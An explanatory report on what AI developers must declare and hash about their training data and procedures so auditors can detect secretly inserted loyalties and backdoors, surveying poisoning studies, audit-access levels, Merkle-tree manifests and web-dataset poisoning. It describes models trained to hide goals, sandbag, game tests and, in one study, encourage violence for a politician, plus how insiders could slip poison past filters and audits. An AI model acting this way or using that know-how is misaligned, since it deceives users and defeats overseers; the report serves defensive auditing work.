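# What a declared AI training process must specify for outside auditors to attest to it

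## What it means to declare a training process

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts through training rather than by hand. An employee who can alter what goes into training can give the model a purpose that the company never announced. Because nobody can yet reliably identify a model's goals from its weights, the customers, governments and testers who receive the finished model may be unable to detect that purpose.

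A deliberate, undisclosed addition of this kind is an insertion. Its most serious form is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of the model to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes this from overt loyalty, such as a line favouring someone in a model specification (a company's document on how it intends the model to behave). Customers and regulators can see an overt loyalty and object to it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the research organisation Forethought's summary of the same paper, describes secret loyalties ranging from a model that waits for one trigger and then takes one prepared action to a model that looks for opportunities to help the principal in every situation and chooses its own methods.

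*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI company. It judged that in 2025, secretly training a loyalty to that person into a prominent model took so much technical work that someone would notice. Once AI systems do the research, a chief executive could order them to insert the loyalty with no other human involved, and each loyal generation could build it into the next. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers states more likely attackers than insiders overall, though a state may recruit an insider. It still singles out executives because they can override security controls, explain odd access as a business need and pressure internal reviewers. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and the weights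 and attract less attention.

Testing the finished model has so far given weak protection. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits of model responses mostly missed loyalties planted in models of three sizes, whereas monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples. This is a reason to examine the training inputs and to have the developer record them before anyone asks. A declaration is a developer's record, fixed at a stated time, of the inputs and procedures used to make a model. A commitment is a short cryptographic value computed from a file that lets someone check later that the file hasn't changed. An attestation is an outside auditor's signed statement that the training matched the declaration, including the limits of what the auditor checked.

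### From raw text to a deployed model

What a declaration must cover depends on how developers build models, but few developers publish those details. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception. It documents six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest of which has about 375 billion parameters (weights). The team released 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and the logs of 58 training runs.

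Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The team trained its largest model from scratch to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The pretraining data for the model family included about 10 trillion machine-generated (synthetic) tokens. This stage introduces three artifacts: the dataset, the code that filters it, and the mix, meaning the share of each kind of text. The engineers who run the data pipeline can change all three. Outsiders also have some influence, since anyone can post text that a developer later collects, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering. An insider has more control because they can read the filter before adding text.

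Mid-training continues the same task on a smaller, better-chosen set of data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers prepare the model for reinforcement learning at this stage by giving more weight to mathematics, science and code and by lengthening the text the model can take in at once. The K2 team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for mid-training and included records of AI agents at work. Each document makes up a larger share of this data than it would of the pretraining data, so each one the curator chooses probably has more influence on the model.

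In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task in an environment such as a sandboxed computer or a simulated user, a program scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers who write the demonstrations, tasks and scoring programs can change them, often without anyone outside their team reading the new versions. Some developers add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The order of these stages varies. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, while the largest K2 model went through reinforcement learning first and ended with supervised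 fine-tuning. A declaration therefore has to record the order of the stages as well as their contents.

Some training steps use no data. The K2 team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, for search, tool use and three other domains, then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. Anyone who secretly added a sixth set of weights to such a merge would alter the model without changing any declared dataset.

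At deployment, the company puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, at the start of every conversation. The staff who maintain the product can edit it without retraining the model. Banerjee and Aarne raise the possibility that a malicious system prompt could contain the password for a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model months earlier.

Companies restrict access to these things. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described plans to require authorisation from several people and mandatory code review for production code, so that nobody would have standing high-privilege access to model weights. The scope of such controls matters as much as their existence. In May 2025, the company amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard at the time had to withstand. It has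 since rewritten the policy.

### Fixing the record in advance

The basic tool for pinning down a file is a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. The word "Hello", which differs from it by a single bit in a computer's memory, gives a string that begins 185f8db3. A file of several terabytes also comes out as 64 characters, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can publish the hash of a dataset in March and hand the dataset to an auditor in October. The auditor computes the hash again and compares. (For millions of files, a Merkle tree combines many hashes into one.)

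The March date matters most because someone who writes the record after training knows how the model turned out and roughly what an auditor will ask. They could leave out the files that planted the loyalty, substitute a cleaned copy of the dataset, or train ten models and describe only the run with the tidiest history. If the company lodged its hashes before training began, a cleaned copy won't match the published hash, and any file left off the list was omitted before anyone knew whether the insertion would work.

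However, a hash doesn't show whether a file is harmless, because a poisoned dataset can be hashed just as well as a clean one. A hash from March proves that the file existed then, but not that anyone trained on it.

### Completeness, match and content

An auditor therefore has to answer three separate questions: did anything undeclared also shape the model (completeness), did the declared inputs produce these weights (match), and do the declared inputs carry a hidden goal (content)?

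A declaration can do well on two of these and fail on the third. Suppose an engineer adds loyalty-inducing documents to a dataset before the developer computes its hashes. The developer then declares the full dataset, trains on exactly that data and deploys the result. The record is complete and every hash checks out, but the failure is in the content, and only someone who examines the documents can find it. If the documents are harmless but somebody swaps the weights before they reach customers, the failure is in match, and reading the data won't reveal it.

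Gaps in completeness can be harder to notice. A company may declare a file of synthetic text, hash it correctly and train on it as stated, yet omit the teacher model that wrote the text. The file matches its hash and may look harmless, but the auditor will not know to examine the teacher model.

Establishing a match is harder than comparing two hashes. Training is not deterministic, as Banerjee and Aarne note, so a second run on the same inputs may end with different weights. An auditor who repeats a run therefore has to tolerate some difference, and a small insertion might fit within that tolerance.

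Content is hard to check because there is so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. They start from an experiment in which about 287,000 poisoned tokens were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. To get that many past the filter, an attacker would need to supply about 287 million, or 0.00029 per cent of the data. The estimate extrapolates from models of at most 13 billion parameters to one of 5 trillion, so it is best read as an illustration of scale. It also assumes that the filter never discards harmless text by mistake, which makes the defender's task look easier than it would be.

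### Where companies stand

Tom Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, January 2026) sorts the defences a company might have into three plans. Under Plan A, the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt, audits the trained model, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B drops the tracking, and Plan C keeps only the audits. Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C.

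If that guess was right, an attacker had no need to poison anything, because it would have been easier to fine-tune a copy of the model to be loyal and deploy that copy without an audit. A training declaration does not protect against this unless someone also verifies that the deployed weights are the declared ones. Davidson regards Plan B as a stopgap and thinks Plan A will more likely than not be in place by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because capable AI could have sped up the engineering by then. This is a reasonable forecast of the engineering effort, but if the AI systems that build the tracking are already loyal to an attacker, the tracking itself would be in doubt.

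At least one company has since made progress. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, reports a prototype that runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights, which is part of what Plan B requires. Anthropic also aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, partly to ensure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated training. These records would be a step towards Plan A, though in the roadmap the company keeps and analyses them for itself.

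Internal review of data has a mixed record as a substitute. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of retired targets, describes checking a sample of post-training data and rewards against Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic stopped running the check routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. But the check looked for egregious conflicts that Claude could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence that nobody has planted data designed to look innocent.

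### Which records, and who sees them

The IAPS report is more specific than "tracking all the data" about what to record. For each training step, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a developer might store some or all of the following: the weights before and after, the gradients (the computed direction of the adjustment), the optimizer's internal state, the hyperparameters (training settings), the loss (the model's measured error), the random seeds and the batch of data. For pretraining text, they want a stable source address and a timestamp. For synthetic text, they want the identity of the model that wrote each sample, because a model can pass traits to a closely related model through text that seems unrelated to those traits. They also list logs of every filter and transformation, auditable custody records for purchased data, signed checkpoints, and a record of who approved each deployment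 and after what tests.

They concede that the step-by-step records would probably create major storage bottlenecks. The final weights of K2-Horizon's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, so the weights from 1,000 steps would fill about 758 terabytes, not counting gradients or optimizer states. The team published 68 checkpoints of that model instead. Step-by-step records and published checkpoints differ in granularity, the size of the smallest item that a declaration identifies separately. An auditor with 68 checkpoints has to take the training between them partly on trust.

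*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale for how much trust an auditor extends. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each with deeper access than the one below it.

| Level | Length of audit | Access to training records | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about its training processes | Any intentional concealment |
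| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, subsets of training data | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The training data, detailed logs, and accounts of computing use with cryptographic provenance | Compromised monitoring systems, collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, with inspection of data, weights and deployment settings | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody yet knows |

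Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026, at a loosely estimated $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, and recommended AAL-2, at perhaps $1 million or more, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level is enough to rule out a model's secret loyalty to the company's chief executive, because auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 drops most of that assumption, but its model conclusion covers only undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold of computing power, and a short fine-tuning run could fall below it. Auditors could detect relatively small hidden runs only at AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues thought possible by late 2027 at the earliest, and only if serious investment began soon.

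### Detail against freedom to experiment

More detailed records give an insider fewer places to hide something. They also conflict with how researchers work, since researchers look at a half-finished model and change the plan. The K2 team updated its data mix partway through pretraining the largest model. When a reinforcement-learning recipe for mathematics destabilised the smallest model, the team switched to alternating mathematics with coding. Two other small models tended to fall into repetitive loops, so the team added a brief corrective stage that trained them on examples taken from their own looping outputs. The team could not have hashed those examples in advance because the models had not yet produced them.

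If the team had declared every file and setting before the first step, each of these repairs would have counted as a departure from the declaration. A looser declaration that allowed "a short corrective stage if needed" would have covered them, but it would also have covered a short stage used to plant a loyalty. In a note for Forethought, Davidson suggests particular caution with data generated midway through training, since an attacker with access to the half-trained model might use it to create poisoned data that looks harmless. A company could add such data only after tracing and vetting its origin. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many measures of this sort significantly reduce productivity, and that this friction keeps companies from adopting them.

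Makers of aircraft software and medicines face a similar difficulty and handle it with change control, formal rules for amending an approved process. An AI developer could likewise declare each change just before the run that uses it, so that the record still predates the outcome. But every amendment gives an insider a chance to tamper with the process, and must be reviewed by an auditor who understands why the researchers wanted it.

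## How small a planted goal can be: 250 documents and a model loyal to one politician

The less data an insider needs to plant a behaviour, the more finely a declaration must list the training data. If planting a behaviour took one per cent of the corpus, a table of dataset sizes might expose it, because one per cent of a large corpus is a lot of text to account for. Earlier research on pretraining mostly described the threat as a percentage of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters or only the number of documents.

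### 250 documents

The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. At every size, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, which comes to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes, so the smallest corpus held 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. These documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to plant a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce nonsense once the trigger appears in its input but leaves its writing normal until then.

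The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest's.

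The pattern held for other backdoors. When the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German on a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, at poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

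However, producing gibberish is much simpler than pursuing a goal. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. They didn't plant any behavior that requires a model to work out whose interests are at stake, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters, whereas the largest K2 model has about 375 billion. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded.

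A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. The researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor survived the clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning used to do this. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, a trigger that could turn up in ordinary work set off the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figure for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent was 13.1 per cent, so the larger models were more vulnerable. Scores on standard capability tests stayed within a point of those of unpoisoned models, so these tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

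But those results took 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer kind of trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. The evidence therefore supports saying that a pretraining backdoor can survive all later training, but not that 250 documents are enough to plant one that does. The planted behaviour was also still a fixed command.

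### What a random audit would find

At roughly 1,000 tokens per document, the corpus for a 13-billion-parameter model holds about 250 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents are one in a million. An auditor who draws 10,000 documents at random has about a 1 per cent chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, or 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor has to draw about 3 million. Reading those at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

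An auditor looking for 250 poisoned documents needs to read the same share of a corpus of any size, so the number of documents to read grows with the corpus. That share is 1.2 per cent, or three million documents out of 250 million. The largest K2 model's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would make about 15 billion documents of this length, so the auditor would have to read about 180 million.

All this assumes that auditors recognise every poisoned document they read. An auditor who misses half of them has to read twice as many documents. An AI system could read the whole corpus instead, but if it flagged one in every thousand harmless documents, someone would have to sort through 250,000 false alarms to find at most 250 poisoned documents.

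Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poison an attacker must supply for 250 documents to slip past a filter, using their imagined model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The attacker needs 250,000 documents (287 million tokens) if the filter catches 99.9 per cent of poison, but only 25,000 (about 29 million tokens, or 0.000029 per cent of the corpus) if it catches 99 per cent. They assume 1,150 tokens per document. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680, which raises the totals to 420 million and 42 million tokens without changing the conclusion. A developer cannot simply make the filter stricter, because one that wrongly discarded 1 per cent of the harmless text would throw away a trillion tokens.

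An insider who can run the filter has an easier time than this calculation suggests, because they can keep rewriting 250 documents until all of them pass instead of sending 25,000 and hoping enough get through. Banerjee and Aarne propose canary tests, in which the developer plants known malicious samples and checks that the filter removes them. Such a test could reveal that someone had weakened the filter, but it would not detect documents written to get past a working one. The developer would also have to declare the canaries, because otherwise an insider caught planting poisoned documents could claim they were part of a test.

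### A loyalty takes more data than a trigger

The experiment closest to this threat is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, an open-weight chat model, at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). They wanted the model to behave normally unless a user with extreme views wanted to do something drastic that would help one particular politician. The model was then meant to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage.

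The training file held 60,237 synthetic conversations. The assistant gave this encouragement in some of them and refused in others, either because the user wasn't extreme or because the action would have helped a different politician. The refusals taught the model when to withhold the encouragement. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them behaved disloyally on 22 per cent of conversations that lacked the extreme intent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the model trained with them. The refusals would look like good safety training to an auditor reading one conversation at a time, but they helped keep the loyalty hidden.

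An AI model that had not written any of the training data wrote 200 new conversations that met the conditions. The loyalty appeared in 70.0 per cent of them with the smallest model, 69.5 per cent with the middle one and 70.0 per cent with the largest. When another politician stood to gain, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models through conversation alone. They used five techniques, such as asking directly, writing the opening words of the model's answer for it, and letting the model write both sides of a dialogue. They made 30 attempts with each technique at each level of auditor knowledge. Auditors who did not know the politician's name had a 0 per cent success rate with every technique on every model, even when they knew what kind of user would set the loyalty off. Zero successes in 30 attempts is consistent with a true rate of almost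 10 per cent, but each model produced that result 15 times. When the auditors did know the name, the best technique worked 17 per cent of the time and many still never worked.

An automated auditor, an AI agent that runs whole test conversations, did little better. Its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from untouched ones until it was given both the politician's identity and the triggering conditions. Even with that information, the results were unclear, because the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its test conversations, more than its loyal counterpart did.

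Inspecting the data worked better, though the evidence is thinner than the paper's conclusion implies. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty data into ordinary chat logs at three concentrations and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mix. They had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mix from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data. They then counted how many of those rated 5 were poisoned.

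| Poisoned share of the data | How often the loyalty appeared | Poisoned among those rated 5 | Precision | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23–88% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 | 33% | 6–79% |

With counts this small, precision could be falling steeply or hardly at all. Precision also leaves out the poisoned conversations that the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 conversations from the weakest mix should contain about three poisoned ones, and the monitor gave its top rating to one. Finding one is enough to start an investigation, as the paper points out. But these conversations urged people to commit political violence, which any reader would flag. A loyalty expressed in mild advice would be harder to spot, and some training data passes on a trait while looking harmless. Even in the weakest mix,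 poisoned data was also about 20,000 times as concentrated as in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, which contained 250 poisoned documents.

The three mixes also don't establish how little poisoned data is enough to instill the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty data with more ordinary chat, but kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000 in every mix. So they tested whether the loyalty would survive dilution with clean data, and it did.

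For comparison, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to answer one fixed sentence with another. It learned this backdoor abruptly, between 640 and 832 examples, and was producing the planted reply every time by 896. The loyalty reached 70 per cent only with the whole file of about 60,000 examples. They attribute the gap to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour, which seems right, since the model had to judge a user's intentions and work out who would benefit. But this is one comparison with one hand-built dataset. They expect a well-funded attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable, and such an attacker might well need fewer examples too.

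### Auditors who can search the data

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known test of whether people can find a hidden goal. Anthropic describes it as a game in which four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it did so. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Bricken, Wang and colleagues later had AI agents play the same game, and reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that the key tools for winning were those that interpret a model's internal activity and semantic search of the training data, which finds documents by meaning rather than exact words.

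The teams had an easier task than finding a secret loyalty to a chief executive, because they had only one model to examine and knew it had a hidden objective. Auditors do worse when they must also decide which models have no hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, without saying how any of them had been trained. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, and two once they could do some training of their own.

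Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and measured how often an AI auditor could name the behaviour in ten guesses. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat access and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. On the models hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools. Some tools gave the auditor access to the model's internals, but none let it search the training data. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how much a declaration would add, though its results suggest plenty of room for improvement.

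### Clean data that activates the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where an auditor could not detect a problem by judging each training item separately. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for the name of a bird and receives one that went out of use after the nineteenth century. Afterwards the model answered Michael's unrelated questions in a nineteenth-century manner only 8.1 per cent of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names received current bird names, turned this weak effect into a backdoor. The rate rose to 71.9 per cent for Michael but stayed low when the prompt contained other names.

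The explanation they propose is a matter of contrast. If every example is about birds and every user is Michael, the model cannot tell which of the two features goes with the old-fashioned answer, and training favours the more prominent one, the task. Clean examples of the same task without Michael rule that out, so the model ties the behaviour to the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

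L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here L is the share of the planted trait that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c stand for how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task and to the trigger respectively, and c is much larger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3 per cent without clean data and 76 per cent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In the experiment with those quantities, where the trait was answering in German, the measured figures were 0 and 72 per cent. The formula also implies that with only 250 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data would bring L above 14 per cent.

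The effect extends to harmful behaviour, though more weakly. The team trained a model only on examples of a model gaming its tests under a prompt that asked it to. Under that prompt, 6.7 per cent of the trained model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3 per cent before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7 per cent, when such examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks. Under a normal prompt, the rate of misaligned answers barely changed.

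Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models, mostly using a light form of fine-tuning, and did not test pretraining. The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely. General instruction data had no effect in the bird experiment and only a partial effect in the test-gaming experiment. In most earlier work, including that of Souly and colleagues, the poison worked without help from similar clean data. But a company's fine-tuning data is full of similar tasks in similar formats, so an insider may not need to supply the clean half.

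An auditor who finds a suspicious batch of examples therefore cannot clear it by training a small model on that batch alone and seeing nothing unusual. A fair test also has to include the clean data that accompanied the batch, in the same proportions. To let an auditor rebuild that mixture, a declaration has to identify the clean examples as carefully as the suspicious ones and record which examples were used together in training.

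### Identifying each document

A dataset's total size can't reveal an insertion this small. The K2 team's figure of 15.1 trillion tokens is precise only to 100 billion, about 240,000 times the 420,000 tokens that were enough to plant a backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model. A single hash of the whole dataset would expose a later swap, but if the insider added the documents before the hash was computed, an auditor couldn't use it to check smaller parts of the dataset. Repeating part of the training run could also miss an addition this small.

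The declaration therefore has to identify every document separately. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for 15 billion documents would fill about 480 gigabytes, less than the final weights of the largest K2 model. The hashes are more useful if each is listed with the document's source, the date it arrived and the person or program that added it. Two hundred and fifty dull documents scattered through a corpus will attract no attention, but they would stand out in a list sorted by origin if they all arrived one afternoon through one employee's change to the data pipeline. A careful insider would spread them out, but that takes longer and leaves more entries in the log.

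Auditors also need to be able to search the text. An auditor who suspects a loyalty but doesn't know to whom would have to test the finished model for each possible principal under each possible triggering condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 test conversations per combination, so 100 candidates and 50 conditions would take 100,000 conversations, and they consider such an exhaustive search impractical. Searching the training data for 100 names takes a single pass. In pretraining data, that search might return millions of ordinary news articles, but in a fine-tuning file, where a particular executive has little reason to appear, an auditor would have reason to ask about a few hundred mentions. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that finding the data behind a specific behaviour is easier than filtering out all poison, since the number of catastrophic behaviours may be small. A search by name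 will still miss a loyalty whose training data never names the principal.

If rich goals need more data than simple triggers, random checks become more worthwhile. If someone spread 60,000 poisoned documents through a corpus of 250 million, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 91 per cent chance of including at least one, compared with 1 per cent for 250 poisoned documents. In a corpus of 15 billion, the chance of finding one of the 60,000 falls to 4 per cent. Designing a declaration around the 60,000 figure would be unwise, though, because it comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and from an experiment that did not measure the minimum needed.

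Keeping these records would burden researchers mostly during fine-tuning. Pretraining text largely exists before the run begins, so a program can hash it and record its origin without delaying researchers. Fine-tuning teams write, generate and discard examples every day, and they would have to keep the exact version of each one that reached the model, including those from experiments that later contributed data to the final run.

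## Dataset manifests and the web pages that changed after listing

A manifest lists every item in a dataset, with each item's hash, source and processing history. Publishers of large image datasets left out the hashes. They released lists of web addresses with a caption for each image, and anyone who wanted to train on the images had to download them. Hosting the images would have cost too much and raised privacy and copyright problems. LAION, a German non-profit that published some of the largest lists, downloaded the images to compare them with their captions and then discarded them, according to its *Questions, answered*. In 2023, the publishers learned that whoever controlled an address could change the image behind it, with no hash in the list to reveal the change.

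### Buying lapsed domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a stranger could take over some of these addresses cheaply and legally. A domain name lapses when its owner stops paying, and anyone can then register it. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of each of ten datasets. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because its publisher took nearly a year to assemble the list and some domains lapsed in that time.

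The team bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged the requests for the missing images. They returned only error messages, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. To measure the possible harm, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of it, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60 per cent of the time. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack on two of the datasets and found none.

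Their other attack relied on timing. Many developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation then took on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied articles in order of ID number at a steady pace, so an attacker could use the previous snapshot to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within 30 minutes. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. They consider the figure conservative, but expect bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below it.

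### What publishers have changed since

Content hashes stop an attacker from poisoning a dataset by buying lapsed domains and replacing the images they hosted. The publisher computes a SHA-256 hash of each image when listing it and records the hash beside the image's URL. A later downloader hashes the file that the URL returns and discards it if the two hashes differ, as they would for a poisoned image.

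But the check also rejects harmless changes. When a website resizes a picture or saves it in a newer format, the bytes and the hash change, even though a viewer may see no difference. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash, which gives similar-looking pictures the same value, would keep most of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that produces the same value as the original.

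An AI company can avoid this loss by keeping its own copy of everything it downloads. It hashes the bytes it received and records any later resizing as a processing step, so later changes to the page don't matter. The company has to record what it received because a list of addresses isn't enough to establish that, even when nobody is attacking. The most widely used download tool is *img2dataset*. According to its PyPI page, it skips by default any image whose website sends a header opting out of AI use. Two people who download from the same list a year apart may therefore get different data.

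Six datasets, including several of LAION's, added SHA-256 hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their publishers. The team also added an option to img2dataset to check the hashes. According to documentation on GitHub, the tool computes hashes by default but compares them with the published ones only if the user turns that option on. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

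The Wikimedia development ticket *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records the addition of SHA-256 checksums to a new export that replaces the old snapshots. Wikimedia also dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026. A checksum confirms that a download is intact, but it doesn't remove a malicious edit that the snapshot has already captured. To guard against such edits, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that moderators' corrections could be included.

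Hashes also give no protection against poison that is already on a page when a crawler first visits. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. In their simulation, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. An attempt on a random page therefore has a 0.13 per cent chance of success. Getting 250 poisoned documents into a corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case from 2025, when a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

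Carlini and colleagues assumed that the people who publish and download a dataset are honest. A dishonest insider at an AI company may be one of those people, so a manifest must also cover what happens to a document after it arrives.

### Committing to a billion documents

A Merkle tree lets a company commit to any number of documents with a single hash. Take four documents, A, B, C and D. The company hashes each one. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, does the same for C and D, then joins the two results and hashes them again. The final value is the root, which the company publishes:

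root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that document C belongs to the set. The company hands over C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, joins the result to D's hash, and hashes the pair. The auditor then joins the combined hash of A and B to this new hash, keeping the original order, and hashes once more. If the result matches the published root, C was in the set, and the auditor did not need to see the other three documents.

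The proof for one document in a set of four needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the set adds one more. A billion is just under 2 to the power of 30, so the proof for one document in a billion takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

These proofs cover only the documents an auditor asks about. A company could answer every request honestly and never mention 250 others in the same tree. To rule that out, the auditor needs the full list of document hashes, from which the root can be recomputed. Even the full list protects only the record, not the training itself. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) acknowledges this limit for the tree it proposes for valuing training data.

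A manifest should use SHA-256 or a hash function at least as strong. LAION has relied partly on MD5, for which anyone can now construct two different files with the same hash. This doesn't help a stranger imitate an existing image, but an insider who creates both files could have the harmless one listed and then train on the other.

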